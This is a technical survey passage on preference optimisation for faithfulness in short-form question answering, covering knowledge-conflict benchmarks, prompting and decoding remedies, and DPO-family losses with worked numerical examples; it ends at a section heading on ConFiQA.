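# Preference Optimisation for Faithfulness in Short-Form Question Answering

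## Answering from a given text: the problem and the first remedies, 2021 to 2023

Preference optimisation for faithfulness trains a language model to answer questions from a supplied text rather than from memory. A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. In the process it absorbs facts, which are spread across its numerical weights and which researchers call its parametric knowledge. For example, a model given the prompt "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest", although the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

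A language model's parametric knowledge goes out of date and is thin on obscure subjects, so many systems look things up before answering. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to the user's question, the system adds them to the prompt as context, and the model then writes its answer. Retrieval helps only if the model bases its answer on those passages.

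A model given a passage often doesn't answer from it. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a football example. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training data ends in 2025 has "Argentina" in its weights. If it is given a report of the 2026 final and asked who the world champions are, it should answer "Spain", but it may still answer "Argentina". This is called a knowledge conflict, where the passage and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. An answer that repeats the remembered fact despite the passage is called a stubborn answer.

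In short-form question answering, the answer to each question is a name, a date or a phrase. Such questions suit research on knowledge conflicts because a program can mark the responses by searching them for two strings, the answer given in the passage and the answer the model learned in training.

### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied passage, and factual if it agrees with the world. In the football example, "Spain" is both. An answer cannot be both when the passage gives a false answer to the question, and researchers create such passages deliberately.

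*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard illustration. The question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage states that it declared war on Germany in April 1917. An edited version of the passage replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan", which makes "Taiwan" the faithful answer even though it is false. The model in the illustration answered "Germany" both times, and for the edited passage that answer is true but unfaithful.

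Changing "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage tests whether a model uses the text it is given. With the original passage, a model could answer "Germany" correctly from memory, so a correct answer doesn't show that it read the passage. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, make the same point about their own collection of 99,094 edited questions: a test can distinguish a model that follows the passage from one that happens to agree with it only if the passage contradicts what the model remembers. But a model that scores perfectly on counterfactual passages repeats whatever they state, and as Fouilhé and colleagues note, users also want protection against false information planted in a prompt.

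### Swapping entities to expose memory

Longpre and colleagues, at Apple and the University of California, Irvine, automated the edit. Their software filtered Natural Questions, a large set of questions with supporting passages, for questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or location. It then replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with something else.

The choice of replacement answer depends on what one wants to test. In a passage that says the gates of heaven are "guarded by Saint Peter", corpus substitution, the main method, replaces Saint Peter with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as Mary Quant. Popularity substitution also keeps the type but selects the replacement by its Wikipedia page views. Type-swap substitution is meant to produce nonsense, so it uses an answer of a different type, such as the United Nations. Alias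 substitution uses "Simon Peter", which changes the wording without creating a conflict and so serves as a control.

Human graders judged 84% of the corpus substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and identified the expected answer in 82% of cases, compared with 91%. So the edited questions are a little harder than the originals even for people, and a perfect score isn't quite attainable.

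The main model under test was T5, a text-to-text model that the researchers trained to write a short answer from a question and one retrieved passage. They kept only questions that it answered correctly from the original passage, showed it the edited version, and sorted the results into the original answer, the substitute, and anything else. Their summary figure is the memorisation ratio:

M_R = P_o / (P_c + P_o)

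Here P_o is the share of answers that match the original, remembered fact, and P_c is the share that match the passage. (Longpre and colleagues write p_s, for "substitute", where later papers write P_c.)

The model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the passage's answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a second model, trained on news questions, did so in up to 75%. The remaining answers matched neither. In a sample of 40 such answers after corpus substitution, nearly half had no basis in the passage. Before one passage was edited, the model correctly answered that "El Pollo Loco" means "The Crazy Chicken". The edited passage said it means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

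Models answered from memory more often when they were larger or when the edited text was implausible. Between T5 models of 60 million and 11 billion parameters, the memorisation ratio on questions close to the training set rose from under 15% to at least 50%. When the edit replaced a number or date with a word, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions, which the researchers interpreted as partial, accidental protection against obviously false documents.

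The most useful finding for later work was that models trained on poorly retrieved passages ignored the context more. A simple explanation is that when a training passage doesn't contain the answer the model must produce, the model can reduce its training error only by recalling the answer, so it learns to recall.

Models of 2026 still fail on counterfactual passages. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, found that Gemma-4-31B answered 85.5% of one set of questions correctly from the original passages but only 42.1% from the counterfactual ones. How often a model fails depends heavily on how the conflict is presented. When Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single assertive sentence before each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed it 99.1% and 98.4% of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues that models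 resist entity swaps more because the rest of the passage still fits the old answer. This seems plausible given what automatic swapping produces, such as a passage in the collection by Ju and colleagues that has the actor David Soul born in "Amritsar, Illinois".

Models can also fail on an altered passage without giving a stubborn answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the real people, places and numbers in Wikipedia extracts with invented ones and asked questions that needed some reasoning. All nine recent models did worse on the reasoning questions whose answers changed with the edit, but when they failed they rarely gave the real-world answer. Unfamiliar material apparently makes reading harder in itself. The memorisation ratio is useful because it counts stubborn answers separately from other mistakes.

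### What the scores count

Most papers in this field report some mixture of the following.

- Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the expected one, after a program strips out trivial differences such as punctuation.
- Accuracy (Acc), in the sense common here, is the share of answers that contain the expected one somewhere.
- P_c and P_o are the shares that match the passage's answer and the remembered answer.
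- M_R is the fraction of stubborn answers among those that match one or the other. Some papers report its complement, the update rate.

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat on ConFiQA, their benchmark of counterfactual passages. On the single-step questions, P_c was 61.5% and P_o was 25.6%. The memorisation ratio is therefore 25.6 / (61.5 + 25.6), or 29.4%, and the update rate is 70.6%. The ratio excludes the other 12.9% of answers, which counted as neither.

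The exact-match score for the same answers was 0.5%, even though about three in five contained the passage's answer, because the model replied in full sentences. If the expected answer is "Taiwan" and the model writes "According to the passage, the United States fought Taiwan", the reply counts towards P_c because it contains the answer, but it fails exact match because it includes other words. When Bi and colleagues reworded the prompt, exact match for this model rose from 0.5% to 54.7%, while P_c rose from 61.5% to 77.3%. Most of the gain in exact match must come from shorter answers, since P_c rose by only 16 points. Longpre and colleagues could rely on exact match because they had trained T5 to output bare answers. With chat models, a change in exact match alone is weak evidence of a change in faithfulness.

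Searching for the passage's answer within a response causes the opposite problem. "The passage says Taiwan, but the United States actually fought Germany" would count as a match because it contains "Taiwan", even though it rejects the passage's answer. Bi and colleagues therefore exclude from P_c any response that negates the passage's answer or also gives the original one.

The memorisation ratio can also mislead, because a model can score low without reading the passage accurately. Longpre and colleagues tested a reader that can only copy a stretch of the passage. Its ratio was close to zero because the edit had removed the original answer from the text. But it still got at least 15% of the edited questions wrong, and 27% on news articles, although it had answered all of them correctly before the edit. A low ratio can also mean that the model never knew the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues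 found that the smaller Pythia models could recall no book authors, so their near-zero rate of remembered answers on book questions was not evidence of careful reading. Careful studies therefore first filter for questions that the model can already answer.

### Rewording the prompt

Before anyone applied preference training to the problem, researchers tried changing the prompt, the way the model picks each token, and the training data. The models and scores from those experiments are long out of date, but later papers still use the methods as baselines.

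The easiest remedy is to reword the prompt. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, compared several templates. The base prompt gives the passage and then the question. An attributed prompt adds a phrase such as "based on the given text" to the question. An instruction prompt opens by telling the model to read the passage, in wording that the researchers had a language model generate and select. The opinion-based prompt turns the passage into a statement by a narrator ("Bob said, ...") and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The thinking is that a question of fact has one answer, which the model may be able to recall from memory, whereas a question about Bob's opinion requires it to attend to what Bob said.

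They ran the templates on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using Natural Questions with swapped entities and keeping only questions the model answered correctly without a passage.

| Prompt | P_c | P_o | M_R | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.0 | 32.1 | 35.2 | 6.2 |
| Attributed | 71.9 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 29.6 |
| Instruction | 74.2 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 27.1 |
| Opinion-based | 79.4 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 24.9 |
| Opinion and instruction | 79.1 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 48.6 |

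In one test passage, a singer called Bosco replaces Lady Gaga at the 2017 Super Bowl. The model answered "Lady Gaga" with the base, attributed and instruction prompts, and "Bosco" with both opinion-based prompts. On unedited passages, the share of answers containing the right string fell slightly, from 92.1% with the base prompt to 90.5% with the best one.

The paper's headline figure, a memorisation ratio of 3.0%, is lower still. Achieving it took both rewording and up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, each pairing a counterfactual passage with the matching false answer. Under the base prompt, ordinary examples with true passages instead raised the ratio from 35.2% to 53.3%. Presumably, examples in which passage and world agree do not teach the model to prefer the passage. The choice of examples also determines what the model can learn in later work on preference training.

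The effect of a prompt could depend heavily on its wording and on the model, so a template's success on one model was weak evidence that it would work on another. When Bi and colleagues applied the combined opinion and instruction prompt to Llama-3-8B-instruct, P_c fell slightly, from 35.8% to 32.7%. With the plain attributed prompt, it fell to 25.7%. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models and found that changing only the form of the question could shift the share of remembered answers by as much as 95 percentage points. The larger shifts came from comparisons such as a plain question against an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of ...".

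### Subtracting the memory

Context-aware decoding leaves both the prompt and the weights alone and intervenes when the model picks a token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, start from the observation that one can find out what memory would contribute by removing the passage and running the model again. At each step the method computes the model's raw scores (logits) for every possible next token twice, once with passage and question and once with the question alone. It then samples from

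softmax[ (1 + α) · logit(y | passage, question, answer so far) − α · logit(y | question, answer so far) ]

where y is a candidate token, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α at zero this is ordinary decoding. An equivalent description is that the method multiplies each token's usual probability by a bonus, namely the ratio of its probability with the passage to its probability without it, raised to the power α. Tokens that the passage made more likely go up.

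Their example is again about Argentina. A passage lists World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, the question is how many Argentina has won, and Meta's LLaMA model answers "Two". In an invented illustration of the correction, "Two" scores 3.0 and "Three" scores 2.5 with the passage, and they score 3.0 and 0.5 without it. Ordinary decoding favours "Two". With α = 1, "Two" gets 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 and "Three" gets 2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so "Three" wins. The passage had raised the score of "Three" by 2.0, but not enough to overtake the answer learned in training.

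On NQ-Swap, the set of entity-swapped Natural Questions, the method raised LLaMA-30B's exact match from 9.6% to 37.7%. Some of that gain probably has nothing to do with conflict between the passage and the model's memory, because the same model also improved on the unedited questions, from 23.8% to 34.0%. A model that already reads passages well has less to gain. The 11-billion-parameter version of the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 gained about four points on swapped passages (73.0% to 77.1%) and lost three on ordinary ones (85.5% to 82.5%). Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5 having already trained on Natural Questions.

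The method was attractive because it needs no training, but it requires a second run of the model for every token. It also gives a misleading passage the same boost as a good one, because it includes no check on the passage's quality. A passage that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged does no harm, since the bonus is then 1 for every token. Researchers are still revising the approach, as in Tao and Agrawal's *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026).

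### Training on conflicts

The remaining option is to change the model itself, which Longpre and colleagues had already done in 2021 in the paper that described the problem. They added entity-swapped copies of training passages to the training set, enlarging it by about a quarter, and trained T5 to give the substituted answer. The memorisation ratio on questions from the training set dropped from 29.5% to 2.6%. Exact match on the original versions of those questions, where recall had been useful, fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, but it rose by 7.1 points on questions whose answers had not appeared in training and by 4.4 points on news questions.

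A model that has learnt to rely on every passage will also rely on irrelevant ones, and real search engines return many of them. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) wanted the model to prefer a relevant passage to its parametric knowledge, and its parametric knowledge to an irrelevant passage. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good answers. The ranking the model learns depends on which answer counts as good for each passage.

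| Passage in the training example | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|
| Relevant and true | The true answer, marked "from context" |
| Counterfactual | The false answer in the passage, marked "from context" |
| Irrelevant | The answer the model gave from memory before training, marked "irrelevant context" |
| None | The same remembered answer, marked "empty context" |

The third row addresses a common problem with question-answering datasets, which usually use the true answer as the target whether or not the passage supports it. This teaches a model to ignore its context. When the passage is irrelevant, Li and colleagues instead use the answer the model would have given anyway, right or wrong, so training doesn't push it to recall new facts. The drawback is that each model needs its own training set, built from its earlier answers.

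A T5 model generated the false answers for the counterfactual row, using a prompt that began "Let's play a game of writing fake answers". One of these answers moved the meeting that dissolved the Warsaw Pact from Hungary to Russia, a more believable change than a random swap would usually produce. One test passage placed Roger Waters and David Gilmour in the Rolling Stones. The KAFT model answered "The Rolling Stones (from context)", while the comparison models all answered "Pink Floyd".

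After KAFT, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM followed counterfactual passages 24 times as often as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, which included no counterfactual passages and always had the true answer as the target. A 24-fold rise means the ordinary model followed the passage in at most about 4% of cases. The KAFT model was also six times as good at not taking answers from passages that didn't contain one. It did not learn the false facts as knowledge, since without a passage it gave the counterfactual answers from its training set 0.7% of the time, against 0.6% before training.

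In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues trained the 62-billion-parameter PaLM without any counterfactual passages, but took more care over which passages counted as relevant. The share of counterfactual test passages the model followed rose from 15% to 33%, and to 52% when they also dropped TriviaQA, a dataset whose retrieved passages often fail to support the answer. Bad training examples therefore caused a good part of the model's tendency to ignore the passage, as the retrieval results of Longpre and colleagues had suggested.

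Supervised fine-tuning does not include examples of the mistake. The training raises the probability of "The Rolling Stones" for that passage, but nothing in the data marks "Pink Floyd" as wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KnowPO* that without such negative examples, fine-tuned models may still ignore relevant passages or use material from irrelevant ones.

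## How training on preference pairs works, and where short answers strain it

Training only on good answers can make bad answers more likely too. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-350M, on the better reply from each pair in a set of conversations. Both the better and the worse replies became more probable, and the worse ones sometimes became the more probable of the two, presumably because both were in the style the model was learning. Something similar could happen when a model answers questions about a passage. "Taiwan" and "Germany" are both plausible kinds of short answer to a question about whom the United States fought, so training on such answers may make both more likely.

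Each example in preference training is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a chosen completion y_w and a rejected completion y_l (w and l stand for "winner" and "loser"). In training for faithfulness, the prompt is a passage with a question, the chosen completion gives the passage's answer, and the rejected completion is usually the stubborn answer.

### From preferences to a reward

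The older way of using such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two completions to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns their choices into scores. It assumes that each completion has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring one completion to another depends on the difference:

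p(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances.

A separate neural network, the reward model, learns these scores by minimising −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over the collected pairs. The language model then trains to write completions that score highly. If nothing held it back, it could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model:

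maximise the average of r(x, y), minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalises π for moving away from π_ref.

The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It samples completions from the model, scores them, and adjusts the weights, limiting the size of each step. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that PPO also needs a critic, a network that estimates the expected reward. This brings the number of networks to four, and training can be unstable.

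### Deriving the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same objective can be solved analytically, which makes it possible to train on the pairs directly. The method, DPO, needs no reward model, critic or sampling during training.

The derivation starts by asking which model would be best if the reward were known. For one prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible completions:

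Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Now define a candidate solution,

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the sum turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

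The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). With β = 0.5, one extra unit of reward multiplies a completion's odds against a rival by e², or about 7.4. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A small β therefore lets the model move much further from where it started.

This solution is no use by itself, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best model:

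r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both completions share a prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π\* and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss for one pair:

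L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

The quantity in square brackets is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues call β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) the implicit reward of a completion. This reward is positive if training has made the completion more likely than under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely.

In the DPO paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

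Faithfulness pairs do not fit the Bradley-Terry assumption well. A finite difference in reward can describe human raters' choices because raters sometimes disagree. In a faithfulness pair, the passage's answer always wins by rule, and a preference that certain requires an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so how far the model moves depends on β, the learning rate and when training stops.

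The rule has an advantage over raters, who may reward confident prose that is wrong. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, found that standard DPO on general preference data raised Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate from 18.2% to 23.8%.

### A worked example

Take the passage that says the United States declared war on Taiwan. Suppose that before training, the log-probability of the faithful answer "Taiwan" is −6 (a probability of 0.25%) and that of the stubborn answer "Germany" is −2 (13.5%). The remaining probability belongs to other answers and wordings. Let β be 0.5.

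| | Log-probability of "Taiwan" | Log-probability of "Germany" | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −6 | −2 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | −5 | −6 | 5 | 0.079 |
| Outcome B | −7 | −8 | 5 | 0.079 |

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = ln 2 = 0.693. In outcome A, "Taiwan" has gained 1 and "Germany" has lost 4, so the margin is 5 and the loss is −log σ(2.5) = 0.079. With β = 0.1, the margin would have to be 25 to reach that loss.

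Each training step changes the weights in the direction that raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x). The size of the step is proportional to β · σ(−β · margin), so it is largest when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. In the example, the σ factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.076 when the margin reaches 5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

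The weighting causes a problem when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, as it does wherever a model is stubborn. Suppose training has brought "Taiwan" to −5.5 and "Germany" to −4. The margin is 2.5, the loss has dropped to 0.252, and the σ factor has more than halved, to 0.22. Yet "Germany" is still 4.5 times as likely as "Taiwan". The two become equally likely only at a margin of 4, when the loss is 0.127.

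Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of chat preferences, they found that even the best of three reference models favoured the rejected reply in about 45% of pairs. Their remedy, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral on those pairs, which raises the σ factor in the example from 0.22 to 0.68. HyPO's scores on chat benchmarks were on average 41.2% higher than DPO's, in relative terms. The gain might be larger on stubborn answers, where the reference is wrong by design, but chat benchmarks can't measure that.

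### When both answers become less likely

Outcome B has the same loss as outcome A because the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. In outcome B, however, the faithful answer has become less likely than it was before training. "Taiwan" has fallen from 0.25% to 0.09%, and "Germany" from 13.5% to 0.03%.

If one samples answers and counts only these two strings, the memorisation ratio falls from 98% before training to 27% in both outcomes, so it can't distinguish them either. Only P_c, the share of answers that match the passage, would show the difference.

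In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen completions during successful training. They reproduced it in a very small setting, where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to reply in one token whether it agreed. After a round of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen token, they ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts.

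Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 at its lowest, and some of the lost probability went to "No", "Never" and "Maybe". Training the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes".

The cause is how a model scores tokens. It computes a vector, called the hidden embedding, from the text so far and compares it with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves the hidden embedding along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and moving in the remaining direction may raise another token's score more than the chosen token's.

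An invented example with one number per word shows how the opposite answer can gain the most from training. "Yes" is +2, "No" is −1 and "Never" is −2, and the preference pair favours "No" over "Never". The difference between the two is −1 − (−2) = +1, so the training step is positive. With a step of 1, each word's score changes by its own number: "Yes" gains 2, "No" loses 1 and "Never" loses 2. The score for "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both.

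Pairs that differ in one entity closely resemble this one-token case. In "The United States fought Taiwan" and "The United States fought Germany", the first four words contribute the same log-probability, so they cancel out of the margin. The training signal comes from the point where the country's name begins, where the model has the same hidden embedding for both. Two country names probably have similar vectors. If both lose probability, some of it may go to "Austria" or "Japan", answers that would be neither faithful nor true.

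Displacement can also be harmless if the probability moves to another wording of the same answer, such as "It fought Taiwan". It doesn't always happen on this kind of data, since Bi and colleagues found that DPO on faithful and stubborn answers raised the probability of the faithful answers' key tokens.

Razin and colleagues showed the damage it can do in a more realistic case, when they trained models to refuse dangerous requests. For over 70% of the prompts, both sampled completions were already refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

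### Keeping the chosen answer likely

One fix is to penalise any fall in the chosen completion's probability. Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, do this with DPO-Positive, which subtracts an extra term from the margin:

λ · max( 0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_w|x) )

The term is zero as long as the chosen completion is at least as likely as under the reference model. With λ = 5, the loss in outcome A stays at 0.079. In outcome B, the log-probability of "Taiwan" has fallen by 1, so the penalty is 5, the margin shrinks from 5 to 0, and the loss returns to 0.693.

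A more common fix adds supervised fine-tuning on the chosen completion through an extra loss term, −λ log π(y_w|x). With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.579 in outcome A and 0.779 in outcome B. This term still rewards exact imitation of the chosen text when its probability has not fallen, so the model also learns that text's length and phrasing. For short answers, this may raise exact-match scores without making the model more faithful.

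Razin and colleagues preferred filtering the data to adding a likelihood term. The added term prevented the drop in refusals, but removing pairs with similar completions raised the refusal rate further. They measured similarity with the CHES score and kept only the 5% of pairs that scored lowest. To compute the score, they summed the hidden embeddings for each completion, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared length of the chosen completion's sum.

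Their filter would be hard to apply to one-entity pairs. If two completions differ only in the last token, the sums are identical and the score is zero, the highest possible value for two sums of equal length. Filtering would therefore tend to discard the pairs that most cleanly isolate the disputed fact. Phrasing the two answers differently would lower the similarity, but the model might then learn the difference in phrasing.

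Pal and colleagues suggested that displacement comes from pairs with a low edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one completion into the other. Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback and found that edit distance didn't predict displacement, while the CHES score perfectly ranked groups of pairs by how much displacement they caused. However, UltraFeedback consists of freely written chat replies, so the result is weak evidence about pairs that differ only in one name.

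### KTO, ORPO and SimPO

Several later methods change the data or the loss, and three of them are common alternatives to DPO.

| Method | Training data | Reference model | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Prompts, plus pairs for the reward model | Yes | Sampled completions that earn high reward |
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | A wider gap than the reference model had |
| KTO | Single completions marked good or bad | Yes | Good completions gaining probability, bad ones losing it |
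| ORPO | Pairs | No | A likely chosen completion, and higher odds than the rejected one |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | A higher average log-probability per token, by a set amount |

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is based on a theory of how people weigh gains and losses, and doesn't need two completions to the same prompt. If r̂ is log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), the loss on a good completion is λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β(r̂ − z₀) ) ], and the loss on a bad one is λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r̂) ) ]. The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for an uneven mix of good and bad examples. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model overall, so that raising the probability of everything brings no benefit.

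KTO would suit questions where sampling yields only one kind of answer. If a model gives the stubborn answer every time, KTO can use it as a bad example without anyone writing a faithful counterpart. Because KTO scores each completion separately, it also distinguishes the two outcomes in the worked example. With z₀ at zero and both weights at 1, the losses on "Taiwan" and "Germany" add up to 0.50 in outcome A and 0.67 in outcome B. Displacement remains possible because both totals are below the starting total of 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that too high a learning rate can lower the probability of both good and bad completions.

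Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Let p be the geometric mean of a completion's token probabilities, and let its odds be p / (1 − p). Hong and colleagues minimise

−log p(y_w|x) − λ log σ( log[ odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x) ] )

with λ between 0.1 and 0.25 in their main experiments. The first term is the likelihood loss that others add to DPO as a repair, so ORPO has it built in.

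Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removes the reference model and averages over tokens:

−log σ( (β / |y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β / |y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens, and γ is the target margin by which the chosen completion should lead. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the chosen completion had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO trains on that ranking directly, so it avoids premature satisfaction, but it does not prevent displacement. If "Taiwan" and "Germany" have equally many tokens, outcomes A and B again have the same loss, because the gap between the two answers is 1 in both.

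Averaging log-probability over tokens is also less suitable for names than for paragraphs. Suppose a faithful name has four tokens, the first with log-probability −4 and the others almost certain once the first is in place. Its average is about −1. A one-token stubborn answer with log-probability −2 has a lower average, so SimPO ranks the faithful name higher, although the model is about seven times (e²) more likely to give the stubborn answer.

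### How the methods compare

Each of these papers reports that its own method does best, and the ranking changes with the test. Two of the teams trained much the same Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Ethayarajh and colleagues scored KTO at 53.5%, DPO at 40.0% and ORPO at 36.5%. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, Meng and colleagues reported length-adjusted scores of 21.5% for SimPO, 15.1% for DPO, 14.7% for ORPO and 13.1% for KTO.

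The choice of data can matter more than the choice of loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences about Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles. A judge model preferred its summaries to the reference ones 38.3% of the time after DPO and 35.3% after ORPO. When they trained on pairs made from news articles with a larger model's help, the figures rose to 78.5% and 82.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries did at least as well, at 83.4%.

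Fewer comparisons use questions about a passage. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on QuAC, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They planted misleading patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The table gives average accuracy (%) at each level.

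| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers contain a certain keyword | 46.6 / 46.9 | 30.5 / 30.7 | 31.1 / 30.6 |
| Correct answers contain a date | 39.9 / 42.3 | 31.1 / 30.2 | 30.4 / 31.7 |
| The answer comes late in the passage | 43.9 / 32.0 | 30.5 / 30.1 | 30.2 / 29.0 |
| The chosen answer is "no answer" | 46.5 / 10.8 | 30.9 / 28.4 | 30.7 / 20.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning led by 9 to 16 points when the patterns were rare, but its performance collapsed when 90% of the examples taught the model not to answer. DPO held up best in that case. Otherwise, DPO and KTO performed almost equally well.

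These results are weak evidence about answers that models keep giving from memory. The supervised models went through the data three times, while the DPO and KTO models went through it once, at lower learning rates, so their steady 30% may mean that training had barely changed them. Also, in the example pair that Shuieh and colleagues print, the rejected answer is an irrelevant sentence from the passage, so learning to avoid it teaches a model to find the right sentence rather than to set memory aside.

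*Aligning Extraction and Generation for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares DPO, KTO and SimPO on questions with retrieved passages. All three improved the answers. DPO improved accuracy the most, KTO was about level with it, and SimPO trailed. The answers averaged 46 words before training, much longer than a name or a date.

Almost all the evidence on faithful short answers comes from DPO. Bi and colleagues applied its standard loss to faithful and stubborn answers in 2024. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, an audit from September 2026, compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several sampled answers against each other. Judging by their formulas, KTO's unpaired data and ORPO's built-in likelihood term both look useful for one-entity pairs, but the chat and mathematics scores can't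 show whether they are.

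## Context-DPO: pairs of faithful and stubborn answers, December 2024

In December 2024, Bi and colleagues, mostly at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and Microsoft, introduced Context-DPO, which trains models not to give stubborn answers. It uses the standard DPO loss with new training data. Making thousands of preference pairs requires knowing, for each question, both the answer in the passage and the answer the model remembers. To get these answers, the researchers built a benchmark called ConFiQA (Context Faithfulness Question Answering), which they used both to make the pairs and to test the trained models.

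### Building ConFiQA

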